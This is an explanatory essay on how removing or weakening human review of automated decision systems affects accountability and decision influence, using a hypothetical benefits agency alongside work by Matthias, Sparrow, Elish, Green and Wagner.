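# How removing or weakening human review changes an AI system's accountability and its influence on decisions

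## Kinds of human review and kinds of responsibility

In human review, a person checks an AI system's output in a particular case and has some power to change the result. Organisations use it for systems that recommend or make decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview, or which scan goes to a specialist. European Union law requires some form of it for many such systems. Review takes staff time and slows down software that organisations bought partly for its speed, so they shorten it, move it to a later point, reduce it to a signature or drop it.

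Any of these changes can affect decision influence, which is how far the system's output determines or changes the final decisions. They can also affect accountability, the obligation to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Writers disagree about what review is for. Some value it because it keeps a person answerable. Others think a weak reviewer mostly takes the blame for choices made higher up, and still others would keep review only where it improves decisions.

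### One agency, four arrangements

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the arrangements. A software company, the provider, develops a system and sells it to a benefits agency, the deployer, which uses it. The system processes 1,000 files and recommends that the agency stop payment in 200 of them. One of the 200 belongs to a cleaner whose employer reported the same month's wages twice, so on paper he earns too much to qualify. The agency has an official whose job is to check the system's recommendations. Suppose she falls ill on Monday, nobody covers for her, and the 200 files go unread all week.

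Under approval review, no decision takes effect until the reviewer consents, so the cleaner keeps his money in the meantime, and so do any claimants who really have stopped qualifying.

Under veto review, the system's decision takes effect unless a person blocks it, usually within a set time. If the official has until Friday and doesn't step in, all 200 payments stop that evening, including the cleaner's.

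After-the-fact review happens once a decision has taken effect, through an audit, an appeal or a request from the affected person. Under this kind of review, the cleaner's payments stop on Monday morning, before anyone can check the decision. The official's absence affects only how long a mistake lasts. If the cleaner appeals, his appeal waits until she returns, while his rent falls due. If he does not appeal and no audit selects his file, nobody corrects the mistake.

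With no review, her illness makes no difference, because she has no part in the process. The cleaner can complain, but the agency has assigned nobody to look at his file again.

The software is the same in all four arrangements, and so are its errors.

### A gate and a switch

Engineers and lawyers usually call approval review "human in the loop" and veto review "human on the loop". The image of a loop comes from control engineering. *Humanwashing* (2026) reproduces a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues in which a sensor, controller and actuator form a closed path that a person can join as another link. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop only means keeping them informed. The paper argues that describing a human as in, on or next to a loop gives a reader very little idea of who controls what.

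*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial image with the causal question of whether the process could produce an effective decision if the person contributed nothing. If it could not, the person's contribution is constitutive, which the paper also calls a gate. If the process reaches a decision by default and the person can only prevent, modify or override it, the contribution is corrective, or a switch. A mandatory sign-off is a gate however little thought the signer gives it, because the output has no effect until somebody signs.

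On this account, an official under veto review who reads a file, finds it in order and lets the deadline pass makes no causal difference to that decision, since the payment would have stopped anyway. Baum and Laux still see value in her attention, because she would have blocked the decision if the file had been wrong, and an unwatched decision lacks that backing. When she does cast a veto, she is necessary for that one outcome, since the cleaner would otherwise have lost his money. By contrast, an official who must approve decisions is necessary for every stop the agency makes.

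Older scales of automation give no special weight to the difference between requiring human approval and allowing a human veto. The practice of ranking systems by level goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which studied how an operator's control of remote undersea vehicles varies with the degree of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a ten-level version in which the machine's authority rises step by step. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts automatically. The scale presents the step from 5 to 6 as much like the step from 4 to 5.

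In the benefits agency, moving from level 5 to level 6 is a different sort of change because it reverses what happens when the official does nothing. Under approval review, the cleaner keeps being paid if she is on sick leave for a week. Under veto review, the same absence lets a stop take effect, even a wrongful one, and he loses his income. The agency can make this change without altering the software, the official or her training. Nothing it does to the official within approval review has this effect, because even if she becomes slower or busier, a stop still needs her approval. The move also changes who loses money in a backlog. When approvals pile up, the agency keeps paying people it may not owe, whereas a backlog of vetoes leaves claimants without money they may be due.

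The distinction has no practical effect when a conscientious official has a generous deadline and gets to every file, because she will reach the same 200 results either way. It matters when she does not get to every file, as happens in many offices. Baum and Laux offer their distinction as a complement to the scales, which are still useful for separating a veto window of a week from one of a minute.

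Whether a person is a gate also depends on which decision is being considered. Baum and Laux use the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route around traffic. The same is true at the benefits agency. Under approval review, the official is a gate for the 200 recommended stops, but she never sees the other 800 files, and the agency keeps paying those claimants whatever it paid before. If one of them has been getting too little for a year, no arrangement for reviewing stops will reveal it.

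### Presence, timing and strength

A claim that an agency "has human review" may mean only that a person has a role in the process. It leaves open when that person reviews and whether she could realistically reach a different result.

Baum and Laux distinguish reviews by whether the intervention can come before the individual decision takes effect. The number of hours or days matters less. If the agency holds all stops until Friday, an official who goes through the batch on Thursday is still reviewing before the fact. She is too late to prevent anything if the stops take effect at noon and she reviews them at one. Baum and Laux class a weekly audit as corrective but displaced in time, because it changes the system's future behaviour, for example through new thresholds or retraining. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month field study, places its own setting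 in this class for the same reason. Appeals fit less neatly, because a successful appeal reverses the decision in the cleaner's own case, perhaps with back pay, but he has already gone weeks without money.

An organisation can also run several kinds of check at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. An agency that no longer has an official check each file may still employ an analyst who notices, a month later, that double-reported wages keep triggering stops.

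People can also act before the system runs. For example, the agency could forbid any stop that rests on a single month's wages. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for AI agents, which pursue a goal through many small actions. Approving each action would defeat the purpose of delegating, so the paper proposes that the person in charge set rules and escalation conditions in advance, inspect what happened afterwards, and revise the rules. Nobody would check the cleaner's file under the agency's rule, so it is not human review of his case, but it might still protect him better than a tired reviewer would.

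Review is stronger the more the reviewer has the time, information, competence, authority and independence to reach a different result. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) adopts four conditions from earlier research: the reviewer needs a means of overriding the system, relevant information, real authority to use the override, and intentions that fit the role. Its Polish example shows that formal power to override a system is not enough. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but they had heavy caseloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny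 from above.

The benefits agency could reach the same result within a few months without announcing anything. It could double the official's daily quota and change her screen to open on the system's summary, under a red banner, instead of the claimant's documents. Her manager could start asking for written reasons whenever she refuses a stop, but never when she agrees to one. Her title and formal power would not change, and the agency could still truthfully tell a journalist that a person approves each decision.

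Independence is harder to observe than a quota. Baum and Laux suggest testing whether the reviewer could, in principle, have formed the same judgment by independent means. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own reading of the case can pass this test. They contrast her with a hospital clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that she now perceives danger in the system's terms, and uses those terms even when she overrides it. This makes it hard to compare a reviewer's decisions with her unaided judgment, meaning what she would have decided without seeing the output, because after enough years she may have little unaided judgment left.

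Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the evidence. A reviewer may act on a wrong output, as when the official approves stopping the cleaner's payments without opening his wage records. A reviewer may also miss a problem the system did not flag, as when the official overlooks an underpaid claimant because no warning appeared.

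The European Union's TechDispatch argues that a process is in effect automated if the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. Baum and Laux similarly argue that someone who clicks "approve" on everything is not providing oversight, even though the process still requires her approval. They conclude that well-prepared veto review may protect people better than perfunctory approval review. An outsider who knows which kind of review an agency uses therefore knows what happens when the official does nothing, but knows little about how well the official reviews.

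### Who was responsible for the cleaner's lost payment?

"Responsible" has several meanings, and different people can be responsible in each sense. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The official has it from the day she takes the job, whether or not anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues think an organisation should state such a role clearly, fit it to the context, make it achievable with the support available, and ensure it does not conflict with the person's other duties. A duty to examine 400 files properly each day is not achievable, even if the contract requires it.

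Causal responsibility is the difference a person's or system's contribution made to the outcome. For Porter and colleagues, a contribution counts if it was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome, even if it was not the main cause. The employer's double report, the system's recommendation and the official's signature might form such a set, in which case each is a cause. A machine can be causally responsible in this sense and can also have tasks, but on their view it cannot bear moral or legal duties.

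An official can have role responsibility for a decision without causal responsibility for it. Suppose the agency's rules name her as the reviewer of all 200 stops, but the software sends the stop orders to the bank on Monday and puts the files on her screen on Tuesday. She signs, as the rules require. It was her duty to check the cleaner's file, but his payment would have stopped on the same day without her signature.

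The silent official under veto review is a harder case, because the two accounts seem to disagree about her. For Baum and Laux, her silence does not change the outcome. Porter and colleagues count human omissions among the possible causes of harm, and by their test, her not using an available veto seems to belong to the set of conditions that were sufficient for the harm. I would not make too much of the conflict, because the first account describes how a process runs by default and the second is meant for tracing a particular incident. But an investigator who relies on only one account may clear or implicate the official depending on which one they choose.

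Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame. Porter and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she was a cause of it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, she must also have fallen short of a duty or a standard of care. An official with forty seconds per file and no access to wage records may well have signed the cleaner's stop without meeting these conditions. Baum and colleagues add a form of moral responsibility that does not depend on fault. In their account, a person who delegates work to an AI agent must answer to others for what follows, because she could have taken precautions beforehand. If the same reasoning applies to the agency, whoever decided how the system would run would be answerable.

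Legal responsibility, or liability, is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. In the common law of negligence, for instance, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can also be vicariously responsible without having helped cause the harm, as an employer may be for an employee's negligence. The agency might therefore have to pay for the official's carelessness even if no manager did anything wrong.

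Accountability differs from all of these because it needs a second party, a forum such as a tribunal, an auditor or a parliamentary committee. Somebody has to explain the decision to the forum, which can judge the explanation and impose consequences. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm and military teams, takes a related point from the philosopher Shannon Vallor's Edinburgh Declaration, that one should ask to whom an agent is responsible as well as for what. The agency's director may have to account to a tribunal for the cleaner's case although she had never heard of him and deserves no blame, while the official may deserve some blame and never face anyone with the power to question her. If the agency abolishes the official's post, it also removes the duty to check the cleaner's file, but the tribunal can still summon the director if the cleaner has a right to bring his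 case there.

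## The view that a human reviewer keeps someone answerable

The tribunal can summon the director, but she may have little to tell it. She never saw the cleaner's file, she could not have predicted what the software would do with it, and none of her staff decided anything about him. People who want a person in every consequential decision think no organisation should end up in this position. They believe that whenever a decision takes away someone's income or liberty, there should be a particular human who looked at the case, could have decided otherwise and can explain the choice.

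In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) gives two reasons for having a human review an AI system's decisions. The first is that the reviewer may spot a mistake, such as a typing error in a credit applicant's age. The second is that someone will bear the consequences if the system causes harm, and so has an incentive to prevent it. Until someone finds a way to punish an algorithm, Rahwan finds it hard to think of an alternative to holding a person responsible. This second reason can apply even where the software makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer.

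### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the worry its philosophical form. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The operator does if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer does if it has a flaw.
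3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules by which it acts, so its maker can no longer predict or control what it does in a given case.
4. Often the operator cannot supervise it either, because it has information she lacks, works too fast for her, or would cost too much to watch.
5. So these machines will cause some harms for which nobody can justly answer.

Matthias illustrates the second premise with a candle. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no owner could have expected that. For the third premise, he imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting. The system has changed its own settings since it was installed.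 Its maker might be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but the proof does not cover that half-hour. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its maker must allow them.

Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the cost. He is troubled that such cases are multiplying and that people are unlikely to give up the machines.

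Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should stand trial if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The designers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system can make choices its designers did not foresee. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as an artillery officer does by firing, but the more the aircraft itself chooses the targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for the choice. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that people find morally compelling.

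Sparrow thinks this matters because a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that an army that kills people without meeting this condition treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. He concludes that using such weapons would wrong either the victims or the officer who takes the blame.

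The point about relatives also applies to the benefits agency, since the cleaner can reasonably want to know who stopped his money and why. The rest of the argument applies less well. If the agency's software follows fixed rules, its programmers could have worked out in advance how it would handle a double wage report, so on Matthias's account they have not lost control of it. Sparrow likewise thinks that weapons with only limited autonomy raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. The responsibility gap may therefore be small or absent for a program that sorts benefit files, though it is larger if the program keeps adjusting itself to new cases.

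Both philosophers consider human review as a remedy. Matthias discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He notes that an expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the system exists because there is no expert. Sparrow accepts that human approval of every lethal decision would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term, but he expects armies to abandon it as combat gets faster and enemies attack the communication links. Neither reason applies to the benefits agency, which employs an official who can read wage records and does not operate in combat. If its software does create a gap in responsibility, that gap results from the agency's choice to remove her.

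### Tracking and tracing

A reviewer can close the gap only if she has the right kind of control, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people endorsed the principle before anyone had a detailed account of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is her own. They extend that process to include machines and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

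The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if the reasons or facts were different. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was responding to snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

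In the benefits case, a payment is supposed to stop when the claimant earns too much. The software uses the wages on record, which usually match actual earnings, but the cleaner's employer reported his wages twice. If the employer had reported them once, the software would not have stopped his payment, even though his earnings would have been the same. An official who compares the two reports with his payslip can base the decision on what he earned, but a line of code that discards duplicates would also correct the error.

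The second condition is tracing. At least one human involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. Suppose the provider's engineers know that duplicate reports look like high earnings, but assume the agency checks for them. The director knows that she answers for wrongful stops, but believes the software removes duplicates. Nobody has told the official about duplicates. The agency then fails the condition, even though a human approves every stop.

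This account gives only limited support to case-by-case review. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a weapon can be under control without a person approving each attack, provided that the commander understands the weapon and confines it to suitable operations. Similarly, a well-informed director might meet the tracing condition even if no official read the files. The official would still be necessary if claimants' circumstances varied in ways that only a person reading the files would notice, because the system would fail to track those differences without her.

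### Reasons and a hearing

Under the due-process argument, an agency that takes away a claimant's money owes him notice, reasons and a chance to reply to someone who can change the result. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that he needs the reasons in order to reply, because people can tell their own story only if they know the story others are telling about them. The cleaner cannot object to the double report until somebody tells him that, according to the agency, he earned twice his actual wages.

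This view is different from the claim that humans decide more accurately, though the two are easily confused. As Crootof and colleagues note, courts and scholars often defend due process on grounds of accuracy, and the US Supreme Court has described its function as minimising the risk of mistaken decisions. This defence depends on error rates, so the case for hearings would weaken if software made fewer mistakes than officials who held them.

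The other defence of human review does not depend on error rates. A second claimant, whose payments the agency was right to stop, would not get his money back through a hearing, but he would learn the reason, could decide whether to accept or fight it, and would have some say in how the agency described him. Crootof and colleagues discuss this idea as a matter of dignity and distinguish two versions. In the strong version, a human's involvement makes a decision more humane in itself. In the weaker version, which they find perhaps more palatable, the human matters because of what she does for the person, such as letting him contest the decision. The weaker version is also easier to defend, because the strong one seems to value an official's involvement even if she reads nothing.

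Approval review does not by itself give the claimant a hearing. The cleaner never meets the official who checks his file and does not know what she read. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system and tending to neglect whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it. By this standard, the agency might do better to move its official from routine approvals to hearing claimants who object, before their payments stop, even though she would then see fewer files.

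The official would also need to understand the recommendation well enough to explain it. Otherwise, as Crootof and colleagues point out, she is only rationalising it after the fact. They cite an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. An agency could therefore gain public trust by adding a human reviewer, even if the reviewer can't properly explain its decisions.

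### Nine jobs for one official

Crootof and colleagues criticize policymakers who require a human in the process for rarely saying what that person should do. They list nine possible jobs, several of which are unrelated to accuracy, and one person may do several at once. The last column of the table below applies their list to the benefits agency.

| Job | What the official does | What the agency loses without her |
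|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches errors, allows for unusual circumstances, counters bias | The corrections she would have made |
| Resilience | Takes over or halts the process when the software fails | A way to stop a bad batch |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | An explanation the claimant can answer |
| Dignitary | Treats the claimant as a person | Contact with someone who does so |
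| Accountability | Answers for the decision | A responsible person close to the case |
| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about the risks | The appearance of a safeguard |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Time for someone to notice trouble |
| Warm body | Keeps the work in human hands | Her job |
| Interface | Links the software to the people who use it | Help for people who cannot deal with it alone |

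The agency could replace the reviewer in some of these jobs fairly cheaply. A filter for duplicate wage reports would make some of her corrections, and a three-day delay before every stop would provide friction, but neither would give the cleaner anyone to talk to. If the reviewer was only a stand-in, claimants lose no protection when the agency removes her, and they may benefit if the public can now see that nobody is checking.

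The jobs can also conflict. If an official's job is to slow decisions down, she does it badly by clearing 400 files a day, but a manager who thinks her job is to correct simple errors may be pleased with her. An agency that hasn't decided which job she has will struggle to say whether it can do without her.

### What a signature adds

One objection to the remedy relies on Matthias's first premise. If responsibility requires knowledge and control, a rule that someone must sign cannot make that person responsible. The official with forty seconds per file has neither knowledge nor control. Blaming her would make her what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure.

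Defenders of human review can accept criticism of it and ask for better review. Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold a reviewer responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Their example is a doctor who consults decision-support software but keeps authority over the treatment.

Better review is expensive, and Matthias remarks that if every machine could have a human expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. That seems too strong for the benefits agency, where an official who properly reads every recommendation to stop benefits still doesn't have to read the other 800 files.

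Time alone may not be enough, however. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons that mark aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision to fire, but if the icon is wrong, it is unclear whether he is responsible for the result. An official who sees only the software's summary is in much the same position. She needs the original wage records and permission to spend time on them.

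Another reply is that a reviewer can be responsible because of what she did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to operators, who ought to check beforehand whether a system will let them do their duty. If the official accepted an impossible quota without complaint, she may have to answer for that. But she did not set the quota, and she relied on the provider to build software that she could question. Much of the responsibility therefore lies with her managers and the provider, who had a part in the decision before any file reached her.

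### Whether the gap exists

Some philosophers go further and argue that people higher up remain answerable, so there is no gap for a reviewer to fill. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what the machines do. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

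Critics can draw on an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use for another purpose. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot predict the result, but she must accept being held accountable for it because she chose to rely on a coin. A director who buys software knowing that it will make some unpredictable mistakes seems to be in a similar position. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a lift without proper warnings, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the particular failure, and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. That answer is weaker for the benefits agency, because it could have kept its official.

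Sparrow would reply that it is unfair to punish the director for choices she did not control. This is a good reason not to treat her as though she had personally decided to take the cleaner's money, but a much weaker reason to excuse her from explaining the system, compensating him and fixing the fault, particularly if she agreed to take on those duties. The critics therefore seem right that an organisation can remain accountable without a person reviewing each case.

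The director cannot give a reason that anyone had for stopping this man's payments. The software's logs may show that it counted his wages twice, which explains the stop, but no one judged that he should lose the money. If he lost a month's benefit, a prompt refund and a copy of the log may be all he wants. An explanation from the logs is harder to accept for a prison sentence or a refusal of parole, because the person may live for years with a decision that nobody made.

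## The view that weak review blames the wrong person

If the agency keeps its official, she may well get the blame for a decision she hardly affected. She signed the order that stopped the cleaner's payments, so he at least has a named person to complain about. But she had only forty seconds for his file and would almost certainly have signed whatever the software recommended, so he would have lost his money without her too.

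Critics of weak review think an official's signature can be worse than having nobody obvious to blame. People can stop at the official who signed, when they might otherwise keep asking questions until they reach the managers who bought the software and set the quota. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) gives the example of content moderators on social networks. Software decides which posts look suspicious and which of those a moderator sees, and the moderator ticks boxes that match the company's removal policies. Clyde concludes that these reviewers have responsibility without power, and that the people who run the system and design the review should answer for it.

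### A crash over the Atlantic

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for an operator who takes the blame despite having little control. Such an operator protects the technology, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

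The plane was an Airbus A330, in which the pilots give instructions to a computer and the computer controls the aircraft. Normally the computer overrides any instruction that would cause a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. If it loses an essential sensor reading, it hands primary control to the pilots and no longer protects them from a stall. Elish describes the accident roughly as follows:

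1. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so the pilots had to take over.
2. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled back on his stick, which raised the nose. A voice announced a stall. The correct response was to lower the nose.
3. The other pilot tried to take control. The sticks gave neither man any feel of what the other was doing, and one pushed forward while the other pulled back.
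4. The wings' angle to the air, which should have been about 3 degrees, reached 41. The computer treated such an extreme reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action set off the alarm.
5. The plane hit the ocean four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

Elish accepts that the pilots, who controlled the sticks, should have had the knowledge and time to recover. But other people had designed the sticks and the warnings. Airbus knew that ice could block the sensors on this model and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. The junior pilots had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring than flying. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified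 time to take over, so only the pilot can count as having failed if the handover then goes wrong.

French investigators listed several causes in 2012, including the system's feedback and the crew's training, but American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Elish contrasts this coverage with a 1986 newspaper article in which an expert promised that the computers of an earlier Airbus would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

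In May 2026, a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said that the lower court, which had acquitted both companies in 2023, had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. The conviction is not final, because both companies said they would appeal, according to MercoPress' *Air France and Airbus found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2026). The case shows that a court can hold companies responsible instead of the people closest to an accident, although this one did so 17 years after the crash.

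Elish's claim is about whom the public blames, not who is legally liable, and she does not think that operators always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that it had delivered no dose. The public heard about this nearly two years after the first overdose, after months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a widely reported accident.

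Wrongful benefit stops usually come to light more slowly, one claimant at a time, so the official may be more likely to face a disciplinary hearing than hostile press coverage. She also had less chance of preventing the harm than the pilots, who had training, a loud warning and an available remedy. Nothing on her screen suggested that the cleaner's file was unusual.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

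Governments often require the kind of review that critics distrust. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents from around the world. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned disputed American risk assessment tools used in criminal justice and child welfare. He found three approaches to human oversight.

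Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Green objects that these rules do not apply to most high-stakes government decisions, because those already involve a person at some point. An agency whose decisions do fall under the rules can avoid them by adding a person to sign off on each decision.

Fourteen documents emphasise human discretion. One is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in the Loomis case, which let judges consult a program that scores how likely defendants are to be arrested again, if they also used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have passed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show judges a score that may not change any.

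The other seven require "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but Green finds three recurring conditions. The reviewer must be free to disagree with the system, must understand it, and must not depend on it. He concludes from the research available in 2021 that meeting the first two does not reliably help and that the third may be impossible to meet. People often override good advice and accept bad advice, explanations can make them trust wrong answers more, and training does not eliminate automation bias. However, he cites one evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

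Green's second complaint is that these policies make weak systems look safe. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a second opinion that staff must review. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system.

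American policymakers still favour human review, the remedy he criticises. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as the default safeguard in current plans for government AI, including a White House framework and state bills, and warns that it may become "procedural theater".

Green wants agencies to justify a system before using it, rather than simply remove the reviewer. His process has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report on whether the system should be used for the decision at all. Green would ban some uses however accurate the software is. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is, given what is at stake. If the decision needs little discretion and the software is reliable, he would let the software decide mostly alone, and he warns that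 too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is poor, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the software is used only if research shows that it helps them.

An agency that relies on reviewers must also show that they can catch errors, through experiments before launch and monitoring afterwards. The benefits agency could put twenty files with double wage reports into a practice batch and count how many its officials notice when they spend forty seconds on each file. If they noticed only three, the agency could hardly present its officials as a safeguard against that error.

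In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body such as a city council must approve it before the agency can use the system. The director would have to defend her choice of software in advance, so it would be harder for her to blame the official later.

### Telling real review from nominal review

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for a process that is automated except for a person who rubber-stamps the results. He proposes seven criteria for recognising it.

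| Criterion | Sign that the review is nominal |
|---|---|
| Time | The reviewer has very little time for each case |
| Qualification | She lacks the qualifications for the task |
| Liability | She bears heavy legal liability if something goes wrong |
| Support | She gets little help with demanding or disturbing work |
| Adaptation | She has to adapt to the system, which was not designed around her |
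| Information | She cannot see everything relevant to the decision |
| Authority | She cannot change the result, or very rarely does |

Wagner sets no thresholds, but some of his cases are clear. According to the European Union's border agency, a guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner thinks a guard is unlikely to have much longer to assess an algorithm's suggestion to search a passenger. The guard is still personally liable for a wrongful search, while Wagner found no framework for holding the software's developers liable.

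The liability criterion may seem odd, since Rahwan and others value a reviewer partly because she has something to lose. Wagner suspects that an organisation that gives a reviewer a lot of liability and very little control has hired her to bear the liability. He would match a reviewer's liability to the amount of control she has.

The authority criterion is less convincing. Wagner treats a reviewer who hardly ever disagrees as a probable rubber stamp, but a careful official would also agree nearly every time if the software were nearly always right. Green adds that frequent disagreement doesn't prove the review is good, because reviewers' overrides often make decisions worse. He would improve or stop using software that needs constant correction. A low override rate is therefore a reason to check what time and information the official had before calling her review nominal.

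### "A person decided" and "the system decided"

An institution can also avoid blame by blaming the machine. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, argues that institutions present either a human or the machine as the decision-maker, depending on which account moves responsibility away from them. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, has answered a discrimination suit by saying that the employer decides. In 2024, Air Canada blamed the machine instead. Its chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after booking, and the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument.

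Each of the two companies in these examples gave only one account, so the examples do not show a single institution switching between accounts. The benefits agency could do so, though. It could produce the official's signature if a tribunal asks whether anyone considered the cleaner's circumstances, and blame the software if a minister asks why the official's team approved thirty wrongful stops in a month.

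If the official was going to approve all 200 stops, ending her nominal review hardly changes the software's influence on the results. The same 200 people lose their payments, though the stops no longer wait when she is ill. The agency, however, can no longer say that one of its officials decided. It may also come under rules for fully automated decisions, which Wagner says do not apply while a person rubber-stamps the output.

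Removing the official improves accountability only if the tribunal treats the software's output as the agency's own act, as the Canadian tribunal did with the chatbot. Removing the official also does nothing to correct the software. Green points out that a right to human review after the event relies on people to complain once they have been harmed, and many do not know how.

### Carelessness and gross errors

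Even with forty seconds per file, the official can do the job well or badly, and she has less reason to read the files if only the agency answers for mistakes. A fine might not give her more reason, because it would come out of the agency's budget, and it might not affect the director personally either.

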